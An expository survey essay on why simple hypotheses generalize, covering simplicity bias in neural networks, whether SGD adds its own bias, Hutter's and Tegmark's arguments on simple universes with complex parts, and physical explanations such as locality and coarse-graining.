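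The networks predicted simple functions well with a standard deviation of 1. With a standard deviation of 8, they did significantly worse and usually arrived at functions more complex than the true one. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex functions.

The chaotic networks were still biased toward simple functions, the simplest of which were an estimated $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. But this bias was too weak to offset the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel, and the network is about as likely to compute a function of one complexity as of another. The networks with smaller weights came close to this. If the probability falls more slowly as $K$ increases, most random networks compute complex functions, even though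 each simple function is more likely than each complex one.

A rough calculation shows how much the rate matters. Suppose there are $N$ inputs, and a function of complexity $K$ has a prior weight of $2^{-\alpha K}$. The functions of complexity $K$ together have a weight of $2^{(1-\alpha)K}$, so if $\alpha$ is below 1, the most complex functions, with $K$ near $N$, dominate. Each training example rules out about half of them. After $m$ examples, their remaining weight is about $2^{(1-\alpha)N - m}$, while a true function of complexity $k$ still has a weight of $2^{-\alpha k}$. The true function therefore has more weight than all the complex ones together when

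$$m \;>\; (1-\alpha)N + \alpha k.$$

For a true function with a complexity of 20 bits, the required number of examples is about:

| $\alpha$ | With 128 inputs | With 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 31 | 1,018 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 5,010 |
| 0 | 128 | 10,000 |

In the last row the learner has no bias and has to see every input, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. The calculation leaves out functions that are almost right, so it overstates the damage from a weak bias. But it supports the paper's conclusion that a slightly weaker bias can spoil generalization, and it suggests that the damage is much greater with many inputs than in the experiment's small domain.

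The probabilities $2^{-K}$ resemble the weights in Solomonoff's universal prior, but this resemblance does not by itself justify the networks' predictions. As Sterkenburg points out, the theorems about that prior also hold for other weights.

The researchers also limited complexity directly by discarding every function above a chosen complexity, using 100 training examples. When a learner picked at random among the remaining functions that fit the examples, its error grew in proportion to the limit, much as bounds based on the size of a class suggest. Raising the limit above the complexity of the true function made little difference to the strongly biased network, because its bias had much the same effect as restricting a learner to a small class.

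The size of the initial weights can also affect how training proceeds, so the experiment may have changed more than the prior. But training is unlikely to account for most of the difference, because the researchers could roughly predict the complexity of the trained networks' functions from the prior and the training data, without modelling the training.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger initial weights and more layers also made predictions worse. When the researchers made the target more complex by replacing a quarter or a half of the MNIST labels with wrong ones, the strongly biased networks lost part of their advantage. The researchers could not repeat the full calculation for images because there are too many functions. They also could not make the bias much stronger than usual, so they tested only what happens when it is too weak.

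### Networks without the bias

Not all neural networks have this bias. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) compared random networks with different components. Most of the networks took two numbers as input, so the researchers could draw the function each one computed as a greyscale image. They measured each function's complexity by how rapidly the shade varied across the image, by the degree of the polynomials needed to approximate the function, and by Lempel–Ziv compression. The three measures mostly agreed.

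Networks of ReLUs computed simple functions however many layers they had and however large their weights were. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, complexity rose sharply as the networks became deeper or the weights larger. Other components also mattered:

| Component | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| Layer normalization, which rescales the values within a layer | Lower |
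| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Lower |
| More neurons per layer | None |
| Multiplying internal values by one another | Higher |

Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference between slow and rapid variation. Its random functions looked like television static. It could be trained like any other network, but it was useless for prediction.

In another experiment, they trained networks to classify lists of whole numbers by the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4. The smaller the divisor, the more often the correct answer changes as the sum increases. ReLU networks learned only the version with 10. They could fit the training data for the other two perfectly but failed on new lists. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once the researchers adjusted the scale of their internal values. So a bias towards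 more complex functions helps when the task requires a complex function, but it was not sufficient, because some activation functions failed at every scale.

The researchers suggest that ReLUs, layer normalization and residual connections became popular partly because they bias networks towards functions that suit real data. If so, networks have a simplicity bias partly because people tried many designs and kept those that worked. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not test it.

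In transformers, the networks behind current language models, layer normalization and residual connections lower complexity. Attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, raises it by multiplying internal values. To measure the overall effect, Teney and colleagues replaced the trained weights of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with random ones and had it generate sequences of 100 tokens. The sequences were fairly compressible, which confirmed an earlier finding by Micah Goldblum and colleagues. Replacing the activation function with tanh or sine made the sequences more complex.

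The bias can also be too strong. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work from the same year on functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. In that work, researchers constructed noisy datasets on which transformers fail to learn because of their "extreme simplicity bias".

How the bias changes with model size is less clear. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), which concerns large forecasting models, suggests that larger models have an additional simplicity bias that helps prevent overfitting. In Teney's random networks, adding neurons did not change the bias. The two findings are compatible if the additional bias comes from training, but the 2025 paper describes that bias as "still not fully explained".

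### What counts as simple

The failures on remainders show that the functions a network learns easily can differ from those that are simple to program. "Divide the sum by 4 and check the remainder" is a very short program, but ReLU networks do not learn it from examples. The same is true of parity functions, which output 1 if an odd number of certain inputs are 1. *Sometimes less is more* notes that parity has long been a standard hard case for gradient-based learning. The difficulty goes back to a 1998 result by Michael Kearns, which showed that algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, never from individual examples, need exponentially many queries to learn the hardest parity functions.

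This limits the comparison with Solomonoff's prior, which gives high weight to every function that has a short program on a universal computer. The simplicity-bias bound guarantees only that the functions a network frequently computes have short descriptions. A network may still almost never compute some other functions with short descriptions. For common networks, these seem to include parity and remainders.

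Compression is also an imperfect measure of complexity. The Lempel–Ziv value depends on the order of the inputs, and it overestimates the complexity of any pattern not made of repeated stretches. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried several other measures, which gave similar results but did not always recognise the same regularities. They left open which measure best captures the regularities of real tasks.

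Researchers have not settled what makes a neural network's function "simple". *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) calls defining this a "fundamental obstacle". It proposes measuring how far the network's output departs from a straight line as its input moves from one data point to another. Researchers can calculate this measure during training, so they can also use it to push a network towards simpler functions. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) argues that many earlier measures worked only on controlled datasets, and proposes one based on frequencies. It also finds that simplicity bias plays different roles in different kinds of image task, so more of it is not necessarily better.

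### How much the optimizer adds

Sampling random parameters until a network fits the data would take far too long for most tasks, so people train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that most reduces the error on a small batch of examples. SGD might have its own bias towards functions that generalize well. If so, the bias of random networks would explain only part of why trained networks generalize well.

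In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared how often SGD finds each function with how often random sampling would find it. They trained a network a million times, from different starting points, to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones using 10,000 images. They defined a function by its labels for 100 test images, which allows about $10^{30}$ functions. They estimated how often random sampling would find each function using a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that matches the behaviour of random networks with infinitely many neurons per layer.

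The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 percent of the probability under both methods, and each function's two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for clothing images, film reviews and radar data. They concluded that SGD is not the main source of the bias, though they found smaller differences between optimizers.

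This agreement is less surprising than $10^{30}$ makes it look. The researchers also found that the networks' mistakes on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a labelling is close to the product of the probabilities for the separate images. Any two methods that make few mistakes and tend to get the same images wrong will therefore agree on the most likely labellings. The result still matters because random sampling made as few mistakes as SGD.

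In 2023, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew network parameters at random until a network fitted all the training examples, a procedure they called Guess and Check. The networks they found this way did about as well on new data as networks trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more space than those that do not. Teney and colleagues replicated the Guess and Check result with a different measure of training error, but not with their unbiased network. This suggests that the settings that generalize well take up most of the space only if the architecture favours simple functions.

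*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) showed that Chiang and colleagues had put SGD at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues used initial weights so large that a network's outputs became extreme as soon as it fitted the data. The training error was then close to zero, so SGD almost stopped adjusting the parameters. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 networks trained to tell 0 from 7 using only 16 images. With the large initial weights, SGD got 83.6 percent of new images right and Guess and Check got 82.8 percent. With standard initial weights, SGD got 96.3 percent right, while Guess and Check did not improve. They also found that adding neurons to each layer helped SGD but not Guess and Check, and that adding layers made both worse.

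Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that gradient descent can be necessary for generalization in a simplified model. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* studies the problem of recovering a table of numbers from a few measurements, when the true table has a simple structure called low rank. The learner represents the table as a product of several matrices. As the matrices become wider, Guess and Check gets worse, until it does no better than a random guess that ignores the data. In the simplest case, this is because a product of very wide random matrices looks like a table of independent random numbers, so the measured part carries no information about the rest. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent does well on this problem. But Alexander and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, Guess and Check becomes perfect as more matrices are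 added to the product. In real networks, Peleg and Hein had found that adding layers made generalization worse.

The most recent attempt to reconcile these results is *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, by Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026). They noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, because Guess and Check takes too long with more. A 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which used much more data and a method from molecular physics, had mostly supported the volume hypothesis. Pakman and colleagues therefore examined training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images.

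They used networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1, so they could count parameter settings instead of measuring volumes. Their smallest network has about 76,000 weights and therefore about $2^{76,000}$ settings. To estimate how many of these have a given accuracy, they changed a few weights at a time and counted how often the process visited each combination of training and test accuracy. They made moves towards frequently visited combinations less likely, until the process visited all combinations about equally often. The more they had to reduce the chance of moving to a combination, the more settings have that combination. The longest run took 27 days.

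For the smallest network, the accuracies on new images were as follows. The gradient descent here uses all the examples at every step:

| Dataset | Training images | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
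| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias matters more as data accumulate. That would fit the 2020 result, in which SGD had no advantage with 10,000 images.

The trend depends partly on how gradient descent's advantage is measured. Differences in accuracy tend to shrink as both methods approach 100 percent. With 30 MNIST images, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many, so by this measure the advantage grew. On the clothing images the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, and with small batches it fell on both datasets. The general conclusion is therefore plausible but not secure, and networks with two-valued weights may differ from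 ordinary ones.

Pakman and colleagues also argue that the volume hypothesis is a consequence of simplicity bias and cannot replace it as an explanation. Simplicity bias is a property of the network alone, because one can measure it before choosing a task. Whether good parameter settings fill a large volume also depends on the task, because the task determines which settings generalize well.

An argument from two 2024 papers connects random sampling to the frequentist account. If a random network computes the true function with probability $p$, Guess and Check needs on average at most $1/p$ attempts to fit the data. It therefore tries only about $1/p$ functions, as if it were choosing from a small class. With $p = 2^{-40}$, the guarantee is about as good as for a 40-bit rule. The architecture has the same role here as the gardener's code, and the guarantee is useful only if the architecture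 makes the true function likely.

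## Whether a simple universe has simple parts

On the whole-universe account, simple hypotheses predict well because a short program generates the universe. But the gardener wants a short rule for frost in one garden. The parts of a simple whole need not be simple, so the short program is not by itself a reason to expect a short rule for the garden.

### What a location costs

If a program generates the whole universe $u$, one can describe any part $x$ by adding a second program $s$ that finds $x$ in $u$ and prints it. The part's Kolmogorov complexity therefore satisfies

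$$K(x) \;\le\; K(u) + \ell(s) + c,$$

where $\ell(s)$ is the length of $s$ and $c$ is a small constant for joining the two programs. This is only an upper limit, and it can be too high to matter. At the lower of Hutter's estimates, a program for physics takes 16,000 bits, so the limit for the gardener's sixty evenings of frost records is above 16,000 bits. But anyone can write down sixty yes-or-no records in about 60 bits.

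Specifying a part's location can also take as many bits as the part itself. Hutter illustrates this with the binary form of Champernowne's sequence. A very short program generates it by counting up from 1 and printing each number in binary without gaps, so 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 becomes 11011100101… The sequence contains every finite string of bits, so it contains a record of every possible garden. The string 1011001, for example, is the 89th number. But to find it, a program needs the number 89, which in binary is the same seven bits.

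Every string of 60 bits appears equally often in the sequence in the long run. Someone who sees 60 bits from a random place far along it might as well be watching 60 coin tosses. A preference for simple rules would not help this person, even though the whole sequence is extremely simple.

A part can also look irregular because some of the data are missing. Schmidhuber points out that the pattern in 1, 2, 3, …, 100 is obvious, but much less obvious to someone who sees only 7, 19, 54 and 57. Specifying which four of the hundred numbers this person sees takes about 22 bits, the same as specifying the four numbers directly.

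### Simple wholes in physics

Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, argues that our universe may be simple as a whole but have parts that take far more information to describe. In quantum mechanics, a system can be in a superposition, which is a combination of several states. Tegmark assumes that the universe began in a state with a short description and has followed the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of how quantum states change, ever since. On this assumption, the early universe was a superposition of very slightly different distributions of matter. Gravity amplified the differences, so the universe is now a superposition of branches in which, for example, the Earth formed in slightly different places. The whole superposition is still as simple as it was at the start, but an observer sees only one branch, and describing one branch takes an enormous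 amount of information.

In his example, a physicist called Angélica measures the spins of $n$ silver atoms, each equally likely to come out up or down. With 1,000 atoms there are $2^{1000}$ possible results. The final state contains all of them and has a short description, but the Angélica in a typical branch has a list of results that takes about 1,000 bits to write down.

Some interpretations of quantum mechanics hold that measurement picks out one result at random. If they are right, Tegmark's argument fails, because each measurement adds one bit to the description of the universe. So either the universe is not simple, or it is simple but the branch that anyone observes is not, and in both cases Angélica's list takes 1,000 bits to describe.

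In his 2001 reply, *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, Ćirković compares Tegmark's universe to Borges's Library of Babel. The library contains every possible book of a certain length, so a short rule describes it, but any particular book has a long description. Ćirković doubts that the universe as a whole is as simple as Tegmark thinks, partly because black holes may destroy information. More important here, he argues that physics deals only with the information that observers find within a branch, and the gardener's records come from a single branch.

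*Many Worlds in Context* (2009) extends the idea by observing that if we replace our universe with larger and larger collections of universes, we no longer need to specify the initial conditions, then the physical constants, and finally anything at all. But anyone who wants to make a prediction has to put the missing information back by specifying a location in the collection. Hutter says that finding our universe in the collection of all computable universes is as hard as finding an ordinary theory of physics.

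### Hutter's answer

Hutter therefore proposes to count the location as part of the theory. A complete theory has a program $q$ for the universe and a program $s$ that extracts one observer's experience from it. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer has seen so far, he prefers the one with the smallest total length, $\ell(q) + \ell(s)$. For Champernowne's sequence, $q$ is very short, but $s$ has to contain the observer's whole record, so the total is longer than for ordinary physics.

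He estimates that specifying a location in our universe takes few bits. About $3 \times 10^{22}$ stars have ever existed, so picking out the Sun from a list of them ordered by date of birth takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and one person among seven billion takes 33. The total is 111 bits, compared with 16,000 or 160,000 for a physics program.

Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, adds that $s$ usually cannot just copy part of the simulated universe. It also has to turn a description of particles into a description of what the observer experiences, which may take a good deal of computation. He still expects the total description to be short. A brain can store roughly a petabyte, or $8 \times 10^{15}$ bits, and describing a randomly assembled brain state would take about that many. He thinks describing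 a person who really existed takes far fewer, because the laws of physics generate that person's brain. But Leuenberger assumes for simplicity that physics is deterministic. If quantum events influenced what the person remembers, the description would also have to include their outcomes.

Most theories cover only some of an observer's data, and Hutter has a version of the method for these as well. One adds a table $b$ of everything that the theory fails to predict or gets wrong, and minimizes

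$$\ell(q) + \ell(b) + \ell(s).$$

When comparing two theories, we can leave out of the table anything neither of them predicts. For example, a model of the solar system doesn't need to list the positions of cars. For theories that give probabilities, the total log loss replaces the table. It equals $-\log_2 P(o)$, where $P(o)$ is the probability the theory gives to the observations $o$.

Hutter applies the method to the astronomical tables available in 1600. The Sun-centred model needs extra bits to convert its predictions into positions as seen from the Earth. If it and the Earth-centred model were both perfectly accurate, the Sun-centred model would be better only if it were simpler by more bits than the conversion needs. After Kepler's refinements it was also more accurate, so its table of errors was shorter.

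The gardener's dusk rule is a partial theory in this sense. It takes 9 bits and fails on 3 of 60 evenings. Recording the number of failures takes about 6 more bits, and recording which evenings they were takes about 15. Given the temperatures, the rule describes the frost records in about 30 bits instead of 60. A program for the laws of physics is hundreds of times longer, so using it could not shorten the description of this record.

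Hutter's method allows local models, but it ranks them by their own length and errors. The length of the program for the universe does not affect how the gardener compares the dusk rule with a rule about clear skies. The method also does not imply that any short local model will be accurate.

### One room and a thousand rooms

A defender may reply that, with enough data, the program for the universe makes up for its extra length by predicting better. Suppose a 200-bit rule predicts the temperature in one room from the weather and the heating schedule, and the alternative is the 16,000-bit physics program plus 111 bits for location. If the physics program predicts better and saves half a bit per reading, it makes up the 15,911-bit difference after about 32,000 readings. At one reading per hour, this takes about three and a half years. With Hutter's higher estimate of 160,000 bits, it takes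 more than 36 years.

The result is different with many rooms, because they can all share the physics program. For a thousand rooms, separate rules take 200,000 bits, while the physics program with a thousand locations takes 127,000. A preference for shorter hypotheses therefore favors the physics program before anyone has taken a reading. At these figures, the two totals are equal at 180 rooms. Hutter makes a similar general argument against scientists who are content with many separate theories. Nearly all modern theories rely on some of the same mathematics, so combining them usually gives a shorter total than listing them separately.

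But the rules for the rooms can share material too. Perhaps 150 of the 200 bits describe how rooms in general warm up and cool down, and only 50 describe a particular room. The thousand locations can also share the 78 bits for the Sun and the Earth:

| What one describes | Local rules | Physics program and locations |
|---|---|---|
| One room | 200 bits | 16,111 bits |
| A thousand rooms, each described separately | 200,000 bits | 127,000 bits |
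| A thousand rooms, with shared material written once | 50,150 bits | 49,078 bits |

The last row shows almost no difference. A general theory of rooms provides most of the benefit of sharing without including particles or stars.

The comparison also understates the length of the physics program, because it leaves out initial conditions and quantum outcomes. Hutter's estimate covers the laws, about twenty constants and the mathematics needed to state them. These are not enough to work out how thick the walls are or whether a window is open. If the universe began in a simple state, such details depend on the outcomes of very many quantum events. The 75 bits for the Sun also assume one definite list of stars, although the list would differ between quantum branches. Hutter accepts that quantum outcomes add "huge additive constants" to the length of every modern theory.

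The physics program could average over all these outcomes instead of recording them, and use past readings to narrow down what the room is like. But it would then have to infer the walls and the window from the readings, just as someone using the local rule does, and the bits it saves by being a theory of everything would mostly be bits about other places.

### Quantum coins and the universal prior

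Quantum randomness also seems to be a problem for the universal prior itself. The post *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* describes an observer who tosses a quantum coin a million times and gets a sequence with no pattern. According to the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of quantum outcomes, every sequence of 1,000 further tosses has a probability of $2^{-1000}$. But under the universal prior, 1,000 heads in a row are more likely than a typical irregular sequence, because they take fewer extra bits to describe. The post concludes that we should be able to detect a bias towards simple sequences in real quantum coins, but nobody has found one.

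The post is right about the 1,000 heads, but the bias would be far too small to detect. The universal prior includes the hypothesis that the coin is fair. A program that prints the million tosses and then heads forever must specify when to switch, which takes roughly 20 more bits than the fair-coin hypothesis needs for the same record. The program therefore has about a millionth of that hypothesis's weight. This is much more than $2^{-1000}$, but it changes the probability of heads on the next toss by less than one part in a million.

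The objection is stronger against Schmidhuber's version of the whole-universe account, in which apparent randomness comes from a short program. If that version is true, the million tosses have a description almost a million bits shorter than the one the fair-coin hypothesis gives. No one has yet found the hidden patterns that Schmidhuber predicts. Until someone does, the evidence favours a theory with simple laws and incompressible outcomes, under which many parts of the world can be unpredictable.

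### The universal prior without the universe

The defender can also apply the universal prior directly to data from one part of the world, instead of to whole universes. The regret bound then implies that the total loss of a predictor given only the room's readings is at most about 200 bits more than that of the 200-bit rule, whatever happens outside the room.

Müller's theory, which assumes no external world, goes some way in this direction. *Mind before matter* (2018) describes the observer's state as something like a raw dump of all the data in the brain, and Müller looks for a law that acts on such states directly. But the data still cover everything that one observer perceives and remembers, whereas the gardener wants to predict frost without predicting every other experience.

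A universal predictor can learn a simple pattern in part of its data even when the rest has none. Suppose that coin tosses determine the odd-numbered bits of a sequence, and that each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it. The sequence as a whole has no short program, but its even-numbered bits are easy to predict. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that the rescaled form of Solomonoff's predictor eventually learns this pattern, along with any other computable pattern in part of a sequence. Without the rescaling, the predictor can fail even on the repeated bits.

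The predictor may take a very long time to learn the pattern. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the first limits on its errors in this setting. For a pattern with a $k$-bit program, their limit on the sum of the squared errors grows as $k^4 4^k$, which is more than $10^{120}$ for a 200-bit program. They do not know whether a much lower limit holds for patterns in general.

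They have a much better result for classification, where a rule labels inputs that can come from anywhere. Their example is telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is fairly simple, but no simple program generates realistic films, so the usual guarantee for the whole sequence of films and labels is weak. If the rule is $k$ bits long and its running time stays within a fixed limit, their bound on the total squared error grows only slightly faster than $k^3$. They also consider a version of the predictor that takes the films as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. The sum of its errors, not squared, is at most $k \ln 2$ plus a constant, which for a 200-bit rule is about 139 plus the constant.

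Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, gets a similar guarantee for models that predict some of the data and are silent about the rest. The proof uses a simple trick. Let $\xi$ be the universal predictor and let $A$ be the set of positions at which the partial model makes a prediction. One builds a complete hypothesis $\nu$ that follows the partial model at the positions in $A$ and copies the probabilities of $\xi$ everywhere else. Since the two agree outside $A$, only the positions in $A$ contribute to the difference in their losses:

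$$\sum_{t \in A} \log_2 \frac{\nu(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \;\le\; K_\xi(\nu) + C.$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the data before $x_t$, and $K_\xi(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$ that can look up the predictions of $\xi$. The constant $C$ does not depend on the partial model. The predictor therefore loses at most about 200 bits more than a 200-bit partial model on the readings the model covers, however complicated the other data are.

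The trick does not work for Solomonoff's original predictor, because a hypothesis that copies the predictor's predictions may fall outside its hypothesis class. Kusum avoids this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device. It answers at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. No one can build such a predictor, but the result shows that a universal prior can work for a small part of the world without a model of everything else.

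This is a good defence of the method, but it loses the explanation that made the whole-universe account attractive. None of these results gives any reason to expect that a 200-bit rule for the room exists. Sterkenburg compares this kind of guarantee to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach tried to show only that induction will succeed if any method can, not that it will succeed. Like someone who relies on the Occam bound, the defender has a guarantee for short rules that fit, but still needs to explain why there are any.

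### Levels of abstraction

Ruthenis tried in 2025 to connect the simplicity of the whole with simplicity in its parts. Many processes follow laws of their own at a higher level than particles, as in chemistry, evolution and economics. When water boils in a pot, that one fact carries information about every region of the water, so describing each region separately would repeat it many times. Describing the high-level process once and then adding corrections for the details is shorter. Without stable levels of this kind, the high-level variables would wander at random, and recording their path would take many more bits. Ruthenis concludes that histories with levels of abstraction are simpler, so we should expect to live in one.

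The commenter who preferred frequentist justifications objected that if the lowest-level laws and the initial conditions are simple, they already generate the entire history. The motion of the molecules produces the boiling, so the shortest program doesn't need a separate description of boiling. Ruthenis first replied that high-level structure could help shorten the description of the initial conditions, but then conceded that this was not enough. The program can be short as long as one moment in the history has a simple description, even if every other moment is chaos.

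Ruthenis then suggested counting the precision of the initial state. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow large over time. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 is doubled at each step and its whole-number part dropped. Each step moves the binary digits one place to the left, so knowing the first ten digits after 1,000 steps requires the first 1,010 digits of the starting number. A longer history therefore requires specifying more digits, and a fact about a later high-level event might be a concise way to fix many of them at once.

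This only works if the digits have no short description of their own, which the commenter called a prediction that one could test in principle. If a short program generated all the digits, it would again generate the whole history without any help from higher levels. The revised argument therefore assumes that the complete history contains a great deal of incompressible detail, which means giving up the idea that a short program generates everything. The commenter also thought that the simplicity of the fundamental laws would be surprising under such a prior.

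Structured histories also need not be more likely as a group, because there are far fewer of them. A history whose description is 100 bits shorter is $2^{100}$ times as likely under the universal prior, but at most about one history in $2^{100}$ can be that much shorter. The same counting problem arose for the simple functions of neural networks. Particular features of the laws, such as forces that weaken with distance, would be a more direct reason to expect high-level regularities.

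## Why many parts of the world have simple descriptions

In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, participants attributed the success of deep learning to two facts. Neural networks favour simple functions, and simple functions solve most of the tasks people give them. Both facts are necessary, because a learner with a simplicity bias would fail in a world of coin tosses, and by the no-free-lunch theorems a learner without any bias does no better than guessing. One participant thought the second fact would be hard to explain without anthropic reasoning, which takes into account that someone has to exist to observe the world. Another doubted that simplicity was the full explanation, because the choice of architecture matters more than it should if a learner needed only a universal preference for short programs.

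The frequentist and PAC-Bayes guarantees do not show that many parts of the world have simple descriptions, since they hold even when no short rule fits the data. There are several explanations for this simplicity, some of which would apply everywhere and others only to particular kinds of data.

### Simple laws

The most general explanation is that the laws of nature are simple. In 2025 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposed a "principle of nomic simplicity", which states that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Chen accepts that no further argument can ultimately justify the principle. He argues that we need some fundamental principle to explain how induction works, and that this one is a good candidate.

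The principle would hold everywhere, but simple laws do not guarantee a simple rule for predicting frost in one garden. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* also objects that such a general claim about the whole world is hard to defend.

### Locality, symmetry and hierarchy

*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) starts from more specific properties of physical laws. There are $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 shades, and an arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would need a separate entry for each image. Neural networks with a few million parameters can do this task, so the rules people care about must be a tiny and unusual fraction of all possible rules.

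To show what is unusual about them, the paper works with the negative logarithm of the probability of the data, which physicists call the Hamiltonian:

$$H(x) = -\ln p(x) = a + \sum_i b_i x_i + \sum_{i \le j} c_{ij}\, x_i x_j + \cdots$$

Here $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ are the measurements, and the coefficients $a$, $b_i$, $c_{ij}$ and so on are the numbers a learner has to find. In physics, the series usually stops at terms that multiply between two and four variables together. Most of the remaining terms vanish if the laws are local, meaning that things directly affect only their immediate surroundings. If the laws are also symmetric, for example the same at all times, many coefficients are equal. Suppose a microphone records the air pressure at 1,000 moments:

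| Assumption added | Coefficients to find |
|---|---|
| None | No limit |
| No term multiplies more than two pressures | 501,501 |
| Only neighbouring moments interact | A few thousand |
| The rule is the same at every moment | 3 |

The same kinds of restriction leave the standard model of particle physics with only 32 parameters.

Many data also arise through a series of simple steps. About ten cosmological parameters determine how uneven the early universe was, which determines the pattern of the cosmic microwave background. Radio noise from our galaxy and from the detectors then adds to what a satellite records. The Planck satellite recorded about $10^{12}$ numbers. Lin and colleagues prove that a learner can work back from the data one step at a time and lose only the information that the steps themselves had already destroyed. A deep network can use a few layers for each step, but doing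 everything in one layer can take far more neurons. For example, multiplying 20 numbers takes more than a million neurons in a single hidden layer and roughly 80 in a deep network. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) similarly names locality and compositionality, the building of complicated things from simpler parts, as two key principles behind the success of deep learning.

Locality helps explain why parts of the world have simple descriptions in a way that a short program for the whole universe does not. The rest of the world can affect tonight's frost in a garden only through the air, water and radiation that reach the garden, so a few measurements there can replace information about much of what happened elsewhere. This is true of any region in a universe with local laws, even if the universe began in a state with no short description.

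Lin and colleagues point out that if some of the variables in a simple system are discarded, the others will generally follow a complicated distribution, so a simple system does not guarantee a simple rule for the variables that remain. In a flat magnet, for example, each atom might interact directly with only four neighbours. If the data leave out one atom, its neighbours seem to affect one another, both in pairs and all four at once. The same problem can arise for a gardener who has only a thermometer, because nearly all the variables are missing.

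### Why large-scale behaviour needs few numbers

The gardener's thermometer averages over an enormous number of molecules, and averaging often makes the missing details irrelevant. Physicists call this kind of averaging coarse-graining. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) examines which microscopic parameters still matter at large scales. One of its examples is diffusion, the spreading of a substance through random movements, modelled as a series of hops.

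A simple version shows how the parameters drop out. At each step, a particle on a line moves $j$ places with probability $\theta_j$, where $j$ runs from −3 to 3. The seven probabilities add up to 1, so six of them are free. After $t$ steps, the particle's position has mean $vt$ and variance $\sigma^2 t$, where

$$v = \sum_j j\,\theta_j, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_j j^2\theta_j - v^2.$$

By the central limit theorem, the distribution of positions approaches a normal distribution as $t$ grows. A normal distribution depends only on its mean and variance, so two combinations of the six parameters are enough to describe it, the drift $v$ and the spread $\sigma^2$ (twice the diffusion constant).

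Suppose particle A always moves one place, left or right with equal probability. Particle B stays put three-quarters of the time and otherwise moves two places, again left or right with equal probability. Both have a drift of 0 and a spread of 1:

| Probability | Particle A | Particle B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start after 1 step | 0% | 75% |
| At the start after 2 steps | 50% | 59% |
| At the start after 100 steps | 8.0% | 8.0% |
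| More than 10 places away after 100 steps | 27% | 27% |

Someone who watches every step can soon tell the particles apart, but someone who looks only once every 100 steps would need a vast number of observations to do so.

Machta and colleagues measured such effects with the Fisher information matrix,

$$g_{\mu\nu} = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{\partial \ln p(x)}{\partial \theta_\mu}\,\frac{\partial \ln p(x)}{\partial \theta_\nu},$$

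which records how much the probabilities of the observations change when the parameters change slightly. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of parameters. Moving along one with a large eigenvalue changes the predictions a lot, and moving along one with a small eigenvalue hardly changes them. In the diffusion model and in a model of a magnet, a few directions came to dominate at long times and large distances. *Numerical parameter space compression and its application to microtubule dynamic instability* (2018) applies the method to protein filaments in cells and notes that the parameters that matter are usually combinations of the original ones. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, suggest that this is why a complex world is understandable at all.

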